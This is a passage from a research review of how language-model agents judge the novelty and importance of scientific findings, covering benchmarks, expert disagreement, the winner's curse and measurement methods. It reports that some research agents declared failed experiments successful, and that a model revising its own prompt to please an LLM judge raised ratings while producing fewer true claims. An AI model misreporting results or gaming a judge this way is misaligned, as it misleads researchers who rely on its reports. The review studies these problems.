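A model's judgment of novelty also depends on how the question is worded. Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026), in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, tested six models on ideas from papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. To get clear cases, they took the novel ideas from accepted papers that were rated in the top tenth of their area and whose originality most reviewers had praised and none had disputed. They took the less novel human ideas from rejected papers at the other extreme. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with no access to the literature, produced a third set when asked for a novel idea.

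On single human ideas, the models' macro-F1 scores ranged from 60.7 to 80.5, where random guessing would score about 50. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was fairly reliable on these ideas, but they were easier to judge than most because the researchers had removed every idea that reviewers disagreed about.

Small changes to the instructions had large effects when models compared two ideas. One version added, truthfully, that reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not, without identifying the novel one. This addition could change a model's verdict on more than half of the pairs and its accuracy by more than 50 percentage points, though it made one model more accurate and another less. Providing related papers or allowing more reasoning helped little, and two systems built specifically to assess novelty did worse than the cheapest ordinary model with a simple prompt.

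The researchers also asked a computer-science professor to compare 30 pairs of ideas, each with one highly rated human idea and one AI idea, without saying which was which. Claude Opus 4.6 had failed to pick the human idea in 25 of the pairs. The professor picked the human idea in all 30 and considered none of the AI ideas novel. This is only one expert, and the researchers deliberately included Claude's failures, so the comparison can't show how common they are, but it does show that they were real errors and not close calls.

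### How far experts disagree

All these comparisons treat expert ratings as the right answer, but experts often disagree. To get a human baseline, Bao and colleagues examined reviews of 26,731 conference submissions and found that independent reviewers put two papers in the same order 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The two experts in the study by Sinhahajari and colleagues agreed on 60% of the research questions, counting ties as a third possible answer.

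Disagreement between experts limits how well any judge can do. If two experts' ratings correlate at 0.41 because each rating combines a shared judgment with personal taste and error, even a judge that knew the shared judgment exactly would correlate with either expert's ratings at only about 0.64, the square root of 0.41. A result of 0.35 is well below 0.64, but closer to it than to 1. The limit in the survey is unknown because the scientists did not exchange hypotheses and each hypothesis usually had one rater.

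Correlations can also make the judges seem worse than the human reviewers. If ratings follow a bell curve, two raters whose ratings have correlation r put a random pair in the same order with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. For r = 0.35 this is about 61%, the same as the reviewers' figure. So the best result in the survey was weak partly because people also agree only weakly with each other.

The figure of 0.41 is from a study cited in *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning* (2026). The study looked at an AI reviewing system, whose correlation with people was 0.42. The table also includes a second comparison by Sinhahajari and colleagues, which used the broader questions that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote under the loosened instructions.

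| Source | Material | Agreement between people | Agreement between judges and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bao and colleagues | Pairs of papers (people) or hypotheses (judges) | 61% | 53% to 61% for novelty |
| Sinhahajari and colleagues | Pairs of research questions | 60% | 22% to 40% |
| Sinhahajari and colleagues | Pairs that included the broader AI questions | 54% | 30% to 40% |
| *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning* | Reviews by an AI system | 0.41 | 0.42 |

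The reviewing system agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another, but its scores may still be inaccurate. A correlation can be high even when a judge squeezes its scores into a narrow range, as with the invented judge whose correlation was 0.94.

Comparisons with a human baseline can also favour the model when the model is compared with the average of several experts' scores but the experts are compared with each other. Averaging cancels some of the experts' errors, so a judge will usually agree better with the average than with any one expert. If two experts correlate at 0.41, a third expert of the same quality would correlate with their average at about 0.49. A model that also correlated with the average at 0.49 would therefore be no better than the third expert, even though it beat the 0.41 baseline. *Unlocking LLM Creativity* acknowledges that its own test of a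 novelty judge may give the judge this slight advantage.

### Choosing claims that other models doubt

One experiment suggests that a model can pick out claims that are both true and surprising, at least to other models. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, pre-registered the success criteria for their main tests. They used a table of the measured performance of every neural network in a fixed family, so they could check any claim about those networks exactly. A typical claim is that a certain change to a network helps more when another component is missing. Of 1,740 possible claims, 198 were true.

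Claude Sonnet 5.5 normally proposed ten claims at once. In the new procedure, it drafted 30 and then, in a separate step, kept ten. It was told to choose claims it believed but expected other models to doubt. A panel of two other Claude models, which took no part in the selection, had rated every possible claim in advance. The researchers adjusted these ratings to match how often such claims were true, then used them to calculate how many true claims to expect.

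In the ordinary procedure, about 7.9 of every ten claims were true, while the panel's ratings implied 6.8. After selection, 8.3 were true, while the ratings implied 5.4. The number of true claims beyond what the panel expected therefore grew by 1.77 per run, mostly because the selected claims were more surprising to the panel.

This result is limited evidence that a model can separate surprising truths from safe or silly claims. It comes from one model and one benchmark, and a few claims that recurred across runs account for much of it. It is also unclear how the model made its choices. When the researchers separately asked Sonnet how likely each claim was, it rated only 27% of the claims it had kept as at least 55% likely, compared with 45% of those it had dropped. A claim that surprises two models may also be obvious to an engineer or already published.

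In the same study, Yang and Shi had a model repeatedly revise the procedure for generating claims to raise an LLM judge's ratings for novelty and quality. The ratings rose, but the share of true claims fell by 46% to 68%. The revised instructions had banned the two kinds of claim that were most often true, on the grounds that experts would find them obvious. A second judge, GPT-6 Astra, also rated the new claims as more novel but gave them lower marks for quality.

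## Why do agents overrate what they find?

The best-supported explanation is selection. When an agent examines many candidates and reports the one that looks best, that candidate is usually worse than it looks, even if the agent has no bias towards optimism. Researchers have measured this effect in systems that revise their own instructions. They have also measured failures to find contrary evidence and a shortage of null hypotheses. It is conjecture that this shortage leads agents to overrate their findings, or that secrecy, effort, preference training or demands for novelty do.

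### Do models value secrets?

People tend to rate information more highly when it is secret, and agents might have picked up the same habit from training on text that people wrote. No published experiment appears to have tested this by giving a language model the same information labeled secret or public and asking how good or important the information was.

*Public-Sharing Labels and Verbatim Field Egress in an MCP-to-A2A Agent Configuration* (2026) used labels of this kind but measured whether one agent copied the information word for word to another. Three versions of GPT-5.6 never copied unlabelled information in 40 trials each, and never copied confidential information either. Claude Sonnet 5 copied unlabelled information in 5 of 40 trials. Copying was so rare without a label that the study couldn't establish whether a confidential label reduces it. Even a clear result would reveal little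 about how agents value information, because an agent may withhold a secret simply to follow instructions.

Secrets are also scarce, and *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) tested how scarcity affects the products that models recommend. The researchers asked models to recommend one of two closely matched products. They added a sentence to one product's description, then raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. The price increase shows how much the sentence was worth. "Only a few left in stock" was worth at most 2% of the price for any model. When prices were equal, GPT-4o nearly always chose the product described as scarce, but it did the same when the added sentence was neutral. Both preferences disappeared when the price rose by about 2%. Claude Sonnet usually avoided the product described as scarce.

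Claims of authority influenced some models much more. When GPT-4o chose headphones, a recommendation by audio experts offset a price increase of about 20%, but the same sentence offset only about 2% when it was used to describe a coffee machine. These are older models, and Buecheler and colleagues tested only one sentence about scarcity. If the pattern extends to research, a phrase such as "from a confidential source" might influence a model more by suggesting expertise than by suggesting rarity.

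Labels can change how models judge identical text. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, asked four models how much they agreed with 4,800 statements on social and political topics, and varied the stated author. All four agreed less when the author was supposedly "a person from China". Secrecy could plausibly affect models' judgments too, but the experiment gives no reason to expect that it would raise ratings.

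### Effort and ownership

People sometimes value work for the effort behind it. In the related sunk-cost effect, they continue a failing project because they have already invested in it. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested for this effect in OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B. The model read business scenarios with and without a sentence about earlier investment and decided whether to continue. Such a sentence raises the share of people who continue by about 35 percentage points, but for the model the difference was zero in nine of twelve versions of the test and less than 2 points in the other three.

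The result is clear for one model, but the scenarios made the right choice easy by stating that continuing had poor prospects and that stopping would be more cost-effective. A weaker tendency might therefore not have appeared. Bose also used only two scenarios, one textbook and one invented.

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, studied the effect of earlier work in a setting closer to research. They built 1,000 small fictional worlds, each with 19 to 29 short documents, and asked ten models questions with known answers. The models could search and open the documents. In one test, nine of the models started with a record of ten search steps that had led nowhere. For comparison, the same models also started with an equally long record of neutral searches. The researchers then checked whether each model's own searches moved to the trail that led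 to the answer.

Eight of the nine models changed direction less often after the dead end. For seven of them, the drop was between 4 and 17 percentage points. Qwen3-Next's drop was far larger. It changed direction in every trial with no earlier record, in 87% of trials after the neutral record and in 23.5% after the dead end. The record's length alone therefore explains only 13 points of its 76.5-point drop.

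Xiao and Yu also described the same earlier work to the agent as either its own or a previous assistant's. This made no detectable difference for any model, which counts against the idea that agents get attached to their own effort as people do. A simpler explanation is that the record of earlier work fills the model's input with names and search terms from the wrong line of search, and the model keeps using them regardless of who produced them. The researchers didn't test that explanation.

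Another test changed the order of two conflicting documents in the search results. The table gives the harm from each condition in percentage points. For the two order tests, harm is the increase in wrong answers when the misleading document comes first. For the other two, it is the decrease in changes of direction.

| Model | Order, agent searches | Order, all evidence supplied | Dead-end record | Record called the agent's own |
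|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.3 | 0.5 | 6.7 | −1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.5 | 0.0 | 7.5 | −0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.0 | 0.0 | 8.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.0 | 0.0 | 15.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.6 (unreliable) | 0.0 | not run | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.0 | −1.0 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.5 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.5 | 7.5 | 63.5 | −8.0 |
| GLM-5 | 7.6 | 0.0 | 17.4 | −3.0 |
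| MiniMax M2.5 | 66.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | −0.5 |

Order mattered much more when agents had to search for the evidence than when they received every relevant document in full. One reason is that agents that searched could answer without opening the correct document. When the misleading document came first, Claude Opus 5 gave no wrong answers in the 58 trials in which it opened the correct document, but it answered wrongly in 43% of the trials in which it didn't. MiniMax M2.5 gave the wrong answer in 66% of trials even after opening the correct document, so opening it wasn't enough for that model. The two settings also differed in other ways, since agents that searched saw short extracts and could use their tools only three times.

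None of these experiments directly tests whether agents overrate findings. They record whether a model continues a project, changes its search or gives a wrong answer, but nobody asked the models how new or important anything was. An agent could change direction readily and still exaggerate what it found next, or follow a poor trail for too long and then describe the result modestly. The order test comes closest, but an agent that relies too heavily on the first document overrates the credibility of that document's claim, not its novelty or value.

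Models may favor their own work more once they have given an answer. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models about the latitudes of cities, then let them reconsider, usually after advice that supposedly came from another model (*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*). Gemma 3, a small Google model, changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the researchers hid its first answer and 13.1% when they left it visible. The difference largely disappeared when the researchers attributed the visible answer to another model.

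These results may differ from those of Xiao and Yu because a finding is more like an answer than a list of searches. But Kumaran and colleagues also found that models gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them. An agent with both tendencies would keep its finding until somebody objected, then abandon it too easily.

Models may also favour their own work without knowing it is theirs. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) summarises evidence that models rate their own writing above other models' writing, even after researchers account for quality. The reason may be that they prefer familiar text. But three of the four models Germani and Spitale tested agreed less with a statement when told they had written it. The two results are compatible, because a text can be familiar to a model whether or not the model is told who wrote it. If familiarity is the cause, an agent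 would overrate another agent's finding as readily as its own if both agents run on the same model.

### Choosing the best-looking candidate

Suppose an agent estimates the value of 100 candidate findings, and its estimates are too high as often as they are too low. It then reports the candidate with the highest estimate. That candidate is probably valuable, but the agent has probably overestimated it, because an overestimate makes a candidate more likely to rank first.

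The size of the effect is easy to calculate if true values and errors are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is a true value plus an error, so the variances add up to 2 and the estimates have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 10 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54, so the highest of 10 estimates averages 1.54 × √2 = 2.18.

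If true values and estimation errors are independent and both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, each accounts on average for half of any estimate. The candidate with the highest estimate out of 10 then has an average true value of 1.09, and its estimate is too high by another 1.09 on average. For 100 candidates, the highest standard normal draw averages 2.51, so the average overestimate is 2.51/√2 = 1.77.

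| Candidates examined | Average estimate for the winner | Average true value of the winner | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

A longer search produces a better winner, but the winner's estimated value grows twice as fast as its true value, so the exaggeration grows too. In this example, an agent could correct for this by halving every estimate. The same candidate would win, and its estimate would be accurate on average. Better measurement would also help. If the standard deviation of the errors fell to 0.5, the estimate for the best-looking of 100 candidates would be only 0.56 too high, and its average true value would rise from 1.77 to 2.24.

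The same errors that lead an agent to overrate its headline finding also lead it to underrate much of what it discards. For example, candidates with an estimate of −2 have an average true value of −1.

*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, traces the name of this effect to a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler. They proposed a hierarchical Bayesian correction, which uses the whole set of options to decide how far to move each estimate towards the average. A later correction to the paper (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced some faulty simulation results but kept the general conclusion that disappointment is smaller when the options' true values are further apart. If one candidate is far better than the others, it doesn't need a lucky error to win.

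An agent can exaggerate a result even when it tests only one change. Suppose the change lowers performance by 1 point, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 1 point. The agent reports the change only if the measured effect is positive, which happens about 16% of the time. In those cases the measured gain averages 0.53 points, although the change does harm. If most of an agent's ideas are bad, reporting only apparent successes can produce many such findings.

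*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured the effect in language-model systems that rewrite their own instructions. Each system tested new versions of its instructions on a set of questions and kept any that scored higher than the current version. Hu and Tang also scored the selected versions on 600 other questions not used to choose them. When the systems chose with 16 questions, their final scores were 13 to 20 percentage points higher than their accuracy on the other 600. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

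The researchers also tested GEPA, a program that improves instructions by analyzing failures. They started it from its own best earlier result, so there was little room for real improvement. The table gives the gains, in percentage points, for sorting general questions by type and sorting bank customers' requests.

| Questions used to choose | Task | Gain on those questions | Gain on other questions |
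|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | General questions | 25.0 | 1.6 |
| 16 | Bank requests | 25.0 | 4.1 |
| 256 | General questions | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| 256 | Bank requests | 3.7 | 1.9 |

GEPA's developers published results on separate test questions, so these figures don't cast doubt on their claims. The figures show what an agent would report if it relied on the scores it had used to choose. Hu and Tang found that their formula for the effect, a more general version of the calculation above, matched the average exaggeration in the first accepted changes. With 16 questions, it predicted 9.0 points, and the observed figure was 9.1. But it was wrong by several points in some individual settings.

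The experiments mostly used small models and didn't include agents that write code or conduct research. Nobody has measured the errors in research agents' estimates of importance, so the size of the effect in their reports is unknown. But if those estimates contain random errors and the agents don't correct for them, an agent that picks the finding with the highest estimate will tend to overrate it.

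An agent's ratings could be well calibrated across everything it examines but too high for the finding it highlights. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) examines a similar problem in studies that use fitted models to choose policies and then to estimate how much those policies help. It concludes that accuracy, calibration and separate training data aren't enough to rule out false gains. A model can be accurate across all options and still make large errors on the ones it selects.

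People can also select from the findings an agent reports. Claude's agents chose 19 findings on enzymes to report, and Anthropic announced one of them. If people use the agent's own ratings to pick from a shortlist, the exaggeration is as large as if the agent had picked the top finding from the full list. People with independent evidence can do better, because they are less likely to repeat the agent's errors.

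### Missing earlier work

An agent can also overrate a finding's novelty because it failed to find the earlier work. In Gupta and Pruthi's study, experts found sources for ideas that had passed an automated search.

Repeated attempts make an agent more likely to mistake an old idea for a new one. Suppose a check misses the source of an old idea 20% of the time, and the agent rewords the idea and tries again whenever the check finds a match. If the misses are independent, the old idea has a 67% chance of passing within five attempts (1 − 0.8⁵). The agent would then call the idea new because one search failed.

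An agent's expectations can also affect its search. In another of Xiao and Yu's tests, a user suggested a wrong answer and asked the agent to check it. The share of trials in which GPT-5.6 Luna retrieved any document supporting the right answer fell by 55.5 percentage points, and its accuracy fell by 43.5 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 retrieved such documents as often as before but still lost 15 points of accuracy, so it failed at a later stage. Three other Claude models, Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, had no detectable loss.

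Luna tended to search for the name the user had suggested, and the keyword search returned documents containing that name. An agent could make a similar mistake if it invents a name for its method and searches for earlier work under that name, because older papers would use different words. Applying the result to novelty is conjecture, since the experiment used factual questions. The effects were also smaller and less consistent when the models stated their own hypotheses, which is closer to what happens when an agent checks its own finding.

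Developers sometimes leave out the literature search deliberately. Trehan and Chopra used four prompts to review research ideas and gave only one of them web access. They designed the other three to match human reviewers, who had reported doing little literature research before writing a review. Without search, a model can judge only whether an idea is new relative to what it already knows, even if its report calls the idea "new" without that qualification.

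### Missing null results

Scientists tend to publish positive results and leave failures unpublished, which researchers call the file-drawer problem. Models learn from the published record, so they may learn too little about how often ideas fail.

Bao and colleagues found one sign of this when they counted how often people and models proposed a null hypothesis, a prediction that an effect is absent, such as "this drug does not affect memory". Scientists did so in 0.8% of papers, and all 26 models did so even less often. In 90.6% of the cases where scientists proposed a null hypothesis, none of the models did. The gap remained when the researchers gave the models more of each paper's introduction, and agents with live web search rarely proposed null hypotheses either.

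The models measurably proposed too few null hypotheses, but the cause is uncertain. Scientists have experience and preliminary results that may help them predict when there will be no effect, and the models had neither. The link to overrated findings is even more speculative, because proposing few null hypotheses is different from misjudging the results of an experiment.

Agents may overrate their findings because the published literature makes new hypotheses seem more likely to be true than they are. Suppose researchers test 100 hypotheses, of which 20 are true, and journals publish 18 of the true ones and 6 of the false ones. Then 75% of the published hypotheses are true. An agent now tests a new hypothesis and gets a result with a likelihood ratio of 3. It should start with a probability of 20%, or odds of 0.25, and end with odds of 0.75, or a probability of 43%. If it starts at the published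 rate of 75%, it ends at 90%. The agent would be far too confident even though it had interpreted both the literature and its own result correctly. No experiment has established that models make this mistake.

Some anecdotal support comes from mathematics. Sawhney and Sellke, mathematicians who used GPT-5 to search for solutions to Erdős problems, said that models are often "overly confident in the power of existing methods" (quoted in Trehan and Chopra). They weren't surprised, because papers rarely explain why an obvious approach fails. A model trained on many successful proofs but few accounts of failed attempts may overestimate how promising a routine method is.

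However, models that learn from research abstracts should encounter null results often. Bao and colleagues checked abstracts from 2010 to 2025 and found null statements in about 26% of those in medicine and 23% of those in social science. They also had a model polish 100,000 abstracts, and the share of null statements didn't change, so models can evidently preserve a null result that somebody else has written. But they don't always report their own null results as faithfully. Trehan and Chopra's agents declared failed experiments successful.

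The problem could also reinforce itself. The share of abstracts without null statements was falling before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, then rose in both fields. If AI assistance contributed to the rise, future models will learn from text with even fewer null results. But the researchers couldn't tell which papers had used AI, and a shift towards large datasets, in which real effects are easier to detect, would also raise the share.

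### Does preference training reward optimism?

Training on people's preferences could teach models to sound optimistic. If two reports describe the same experiment, a rater who can't check either may prefer the one that announces a discovery. A reward model trained on such ratings would then reward the language model for announcing discoveries. Each step is plausible, but no published experiment appears to have tested the whole sequence for research findings.

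Bao and colleagues considered a version of this explanation for the shortage of null hypotheses. Training on preferences can make models sycophantic, meaning too ready to please the user, and users may prefer to hear that an effect exists. If this training were the main cause, base models, which haven't had it, should propose more null hypotheses than models tuned to follow instructions, but they didn't do so consistently.

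This result weakens the case that preference training is to blame and fits better with a cause in the training text, which both kinds of model share. It isn't conclusive, because null hypotheses are so rare that moderate differences are hard to detect, and base models may have produced few because they follow instructions less reliably. The comparison also covers what models propose, not how they rate results, so training text could cause the shortage of null hypotheses while preference training causes exaggerated reports.

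Preference training could reward caution as well as optimism, because raters may like both. A general push towards good news wouldn't explain why Zyskind's models understated novelty or why Kirgis and colleagues' agents hedged so heavily. The effect may vary between developers, depending on what their raters and reward models rate highly.

Yang and Shi's experiment gives the idea some indirect support, because revising instructions to please an LLM judge made the model's claims less often true. They didn't train the model, but preference training also optimises for a judge's approval. Researchers could test the explanation directly by giving the same experimental results to a model before and after preference training and comparing the importance each version assigns to them.

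### Prompts that demand novelty

Many research agents have instructions to be original, some of which are listed in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (Tang and Yang, 2026). The instructions in Agent Laboratory, a system in which several agents discuss a proposal, call for ideas that are "very innovative and unlike anything seen before". The AI Scientist's prompt includes an instruction to make sure the model's ideas are novel. An agent that finds only ordinary ideas must then either fail at the task or describe one of them as new.

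The researchers ran five agent designs with five language models and collected 219,655 ideas across 12 fields. Each run started from five related papers. The researchers measured how far each idea had moved from those papers by converting the texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and calculating the distance between them, where 0 means no difference. The AI ideas averaged a distance of 0.322 from their starting papers, compared with 0.410 for later human papers that cited at least one of the starting papers.

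Four of the five designs could search for more papers, and their averages ranged from 0.313 to 0.382. The simplest design, in which a model wrote one idea without searching, averaged 0.265. Agent Laboratory, whose prompt has the most insistent wording, had the highest average but was still below the human papers. Its agents also discuss and revise their proposals, so the wording may not explain its high average.

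The human comparison may exaggerate the gap. A paper can cite another in passing and be about something different, which would raise the average distance for humans without showing greater originality. Distance is also an imperfect measure of novelty, because an idea close to its starting papers may be new and a distant one may have appeared elsewhere years ago.

Tang and Yang measured how far these agents moved from their starting papers when the prompts demanded novelty, and the distance was modest. They didn't run the same agents without that demand or record how new the agents claimed their ideas were, so the claim that such prompts cause exaggeration remains conjecture. The grand claims in the papers by Trehan and Chopra's agents are consistent with it, but those agents might have made them without being told to be novel.

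A demand for novelty could also strengthen the effect of selection. In Co-Scientist, another of the five designs, agents propose competing hypotheses and rank them by novelty, significance, feasibility and testability. If the novelty ratings contain errors, the winner will tend to be a hypothesis whose novelty the agents overestimated. They might overestimate it because their search missed an earlier paper, and comparing more hypotheses would give them more chances to mistake an old idea for a new one.

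## How can judgments of novelty and importance be measured?

To measure how well an agent judges its findings, researchers need something to compare its ratings with. For novelty, they can search earlier work or ask experts. For importance, they can wait to see what other people pursue and cite, or record whether a reader's decision changed. Each method is prone to errors that can make an agent's judgment look better or worse than it is.

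### Searching for earlier work

Researchers can prove that a finding is old by locating an earlier source, but failing to locate one doesn't prove that the finding is new. If 60 of 100 findings are new to the published record, and the researchers' search misses the sources of 10 of the other 40, they will label 70 findings as new. An agent that gave every finding a 70% chance of being new would look perfectly calibrated, although it was 10 points too confident. This error is especially hard to notice if the researchers use the same search tool as the agent, because both will miss the same papers.

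Experts who search for sources can find some that automated checks miss, as Gupta and Pruthi's experts did, but they are slow. A professor took about five hours to compare 30 pairs of ideas for Sternlicht and colleagues, and ten minutes a pair leaves little time for an exhaustive search. If an agent reports hundreds of findings, researchers will probably learn more from a thorough search on a random sample than from a quick search on all of them.

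### Asking experts

Experts can recognise an old idea in new words and judge whether a result matters. If they don't know who wrote the work, their opinions of AI are less likely to affect their ratings. The main weakness of expert ratings is that experts often disagree. They are also expensive. In the second round of First Proof, two or three referees read each solution without knowing its source, and Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the organisers would have to repeat the refereeing for every new system.

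Experts' ratings of novelty may also reflect their opinion of a paper's quality. Liu and Zhai (2026), in *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, examined papers submitted to the ICLR conference in 2022 and 2023, when its reviewers rated novelty explicitly. From the papers on which reviewers agreed, they took the 100 rated highest for technical novelty and the 100 rated lowest. The conference's decision to accept or reject a paper was enough to identify its group 93.5% of the time.

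Liu and Zhai then tested RAG-Novelty, a system in which a language model rates a paper's novelty after receiving a summary of related papers. Its ratings correlated with the reviewers' at 0.69, but the correlation was still 0.68 when they replaced each summary with one meant for a different paper. Among accepted papers alone, the correlation was close to zero. The system had apparently judged from the title and abstract whether a paper was good, and reviewers also gave good papers high novelty ratings.

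Other benchmarks may have the same problem. *Is this Idea Novel?* takes its human scores from the same two years of reviews. In the test by Sternlicht and colleagues, the novel human ideas came from highly rated papers and the less novel ones from rejected papers. A judge that could recognise good papers might do well on either benchmark even if it couldn't identify novel ideas.

### Testing a novelty measure without right answers

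Liu and Zhai's alternative tests a system's novelty scores without requiring anyone to know how novel a paper is. They give the system a paper and a pool of earlier papers, change the pool, and check whether the score moves in the right direction. Under their three rules, which they call axioms, a paper's score should fall when the pool contains more of its content, rise when the pool becomes less relevant to it, and fall when the pool consists of more recent work.

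The researchers tested ten systems on AI research papers. The table shows how often four of them passed some of the tests. The nearest-paper measure is the distance between a paper and the most similar paper in the pool, using the same kind of text distance as Tang and Yang. NovaScore uses a language model to split a paper into claims and check each one. In the AI Scientist's check, a model gives a verdict after a literature search. This check was tested on only three of the ten research topics.

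| Change to the pool | Nearest-paper measure | NovaScore | The AI Scientist's check | RAG-Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add an exact copy of the paper | 100% | 73% | 70% | 28% |
| Add a paraphrase of the paper | 99% | 49% | 73% | 26% |
| Add a quarter of its claims, spread over several papers | 66% | 43% | 50% | 24% |
| Use papers from a distant field | 100% | 46% | 89% | 29% |
| Use later papers instead of the most recent earlier ones | 42% | 31% | 40% | 17% |

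RAG-Novelty, which had agreed well with reviewers, usually failed to lower a paper's rating when the pool contained an exact copy of it. For more than half of the papers, the rating didn't change at all.

The simple nearest-paper measure did best, but its score often fails to reflect relevant earlier work. Liu and Zhai collected 197 real cases in which a reviewer had disputed a paper's novelty by naming an earlier one. Adding the earlier paper to the pool lowered the score in only 25% of them. The score changes only if the added paper becomes the closest match, and the papers that reviewers named were typically only the eighth closest. OpenNovelty, a system that writes assessments with cited evidence, did better at tracing claims. On two topics, it correctly attributed 76% to 78% of the claims that the researchers had scattered across other papers, and it raised no false alarms on 99 unaltered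 cases.

A system must pass these tests to judge novelty well, but one that calls nearly everything novel could pass them too, because they check only whether its score moves in the right direction. They also don't measure importance.

### Waiting to see what researchers do

Later research can help check whether an idea was important. *HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) had a language model propose 200 research ideas as if it were June 2023, half of them with access to earlier papers. Jiang then searched 27,589 papers from the following 30 months for close matches and scored each idea by the citations and publication venue of its best match, or zero if it had no match. The ideas written with access to earlier papers averaged 0.297 and the others 0.119, but an LLM judge rated the two groups almost equally (7.44 and 7.40 out of 10).

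This method can identify underrated ideas as well as overrated ones. Of the 100 ideas written with access to papers, 23 scored well when compared with later research, but the judge scored them below the median. The judge gave 7.33 to one of these, a technical proposal for making image generators more efficient, which resembled a later paper with 53 citations. It gave an 8 to a broad proposal to apply game theory to groups of AI systems, which matched no later research.

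Among the ideas written with access to papers, those the judge rated more novel tended to score lower when compared with later research, with a correlation of −0.29. Jiang concludes that LLM judges overvalue ideas that merely sound novel. But an idea nobody else thought of scores zero under this method, however good it is, so even a perfect judge of novelty might show a negative correlation. The model's training data also extended to December 2023, so it may have included some of the papers the model was supposed to anticipate.

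In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied the same approach to whole fields. They gave agents the literature published up to the end of 2025 in four areas of AI research, then compared the agents' proposals with papers published between January and August 2026. Six language models each wrote sets of 300 proposals under several kinds of instruction, and some larger sets brought the total to more than 90,000 proposals.

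To compare ideas, the researchers used a model to summarise each document under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. Another model then checked which parts of each human paper appeared in a similar proposal, with rarer kinds of match given more weight. The human papers matched one another on 11% to 14% of the weighted total. The agents' proposals averaged 18% of that human level, or roughly 2% of the total. Their choice of literature was somewhat closer, at 26% of the human level.

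The agents chose the same problem as human researchers more often than the same approach. For example, some large models load parts of themselves from storage when they need them, which is slow. In a 2026 paper, researchers retrained the component that chooses the parts so that it would reuse recently loaded ones. An agent addressed the same problem by predicting which parts the model would need and loading them early. This counts as a mismatch on approach, but the comparison doesn't show that the agent's approach would work worse.

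To find out whether unmatched proposals were overlooked opportunities, Zhong and colleagues had 11 reviewers rate 96 proposals and 96 human papers without telling them which were which. On a scale of 0 to 100, the proposals averaged 38.5 overall and the papers 49.5. Proposals that matched a human paper scored 54.2 for expected success, compared with 46.6 for those that didn't. The researchers conclude that the unmatched proposals were weaker directions, which is possible, but the overall ratings of matched and unmatched proposals barely differed (39.2 and 37.9). Reviewers also guessed that an AI had written 86% of the proposals and 39% of the papers, so the review was less blind than intended.

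A match with later research isn't a reliable sign of quality either. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas but received the lowest overall rating from reviewers, 22.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched far fewer and received 46.9, close to the human average. However, the review included only 16 proposals from each model.

The comparison may also be unfair to the agents. People who published in August 2026 could have read papers from earlier that year, while the agents' library ended in 2025. But four of the six models might have seen 2026 papers during training. This doesn't seem to have helped them, since the two older models, which couldn't have seen such papers, matched more human ideas (26% of the human level, against 14%).

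Citations can also be slow to reward new work, so an agent that correctly identified an unusual idea as important could look wrong for years. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, found that novel papers gain recognition late and are less likely to be among the most cited over a short period. *Triadic Novelty* (2025) found no significant relation between introducing a new topic and citations over five years. *Beyond Single-Dimension Novelty* (2026) found that, among 15,322 articles in one journal, those with only new results received more citations than those that also had new theory and methods.

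### Recording whether a decision changed

Medical researchers measure the value of information more directly, by asking doctors to write down a patient's treatment plan before and after a test. *Association of Amyloid Positron Emission Tomography With Subsequent Change in Clinical Management* (Rabinovici, Gatsonis and colleagues, 2019) did this with brain scans that detect a protein associated with Alzheimer's disease. Within about 90 days of the scan, the plan had changed for 60.2% of 6,905 patients with mild cognitive impairment and 63.5% of 4,504 patients with dementia. A later study, *Amyloid PET and changes in clinical management* (Windon, Gatsonis and colleagues, 2026), found changes for 54% to 60% of patients, depending on their ethnic group.

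Not every change in the 2019 study was due to the scan. Doctors reported that the scan had contributed substantially to 85.2% of the changes, but they may revise a plan within three months for other reasons, and the study had no comparison group. The study also included only patients whose doctors expected the result to affect treatment, so plans would probably change less often for other patients.

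The main weakness of this measure is that a changed decision isn't necessarily a better one. *Amyloid Positron Emission Tomography and Subsequent Health Care Use among Medicare Beneficiaries*, a follow-up by Rabinovici, Carrillo and colleagues, compared scanned patients with similar people who hadn't had the scan. Over a year, 24.0% of the scanned patients and 25.1% of the others went into hospital, a smaller difference than the researchers' target. The scans may have helped patients in ways that hospital admissions don't reflect, but the changed plans alone can't establish that.

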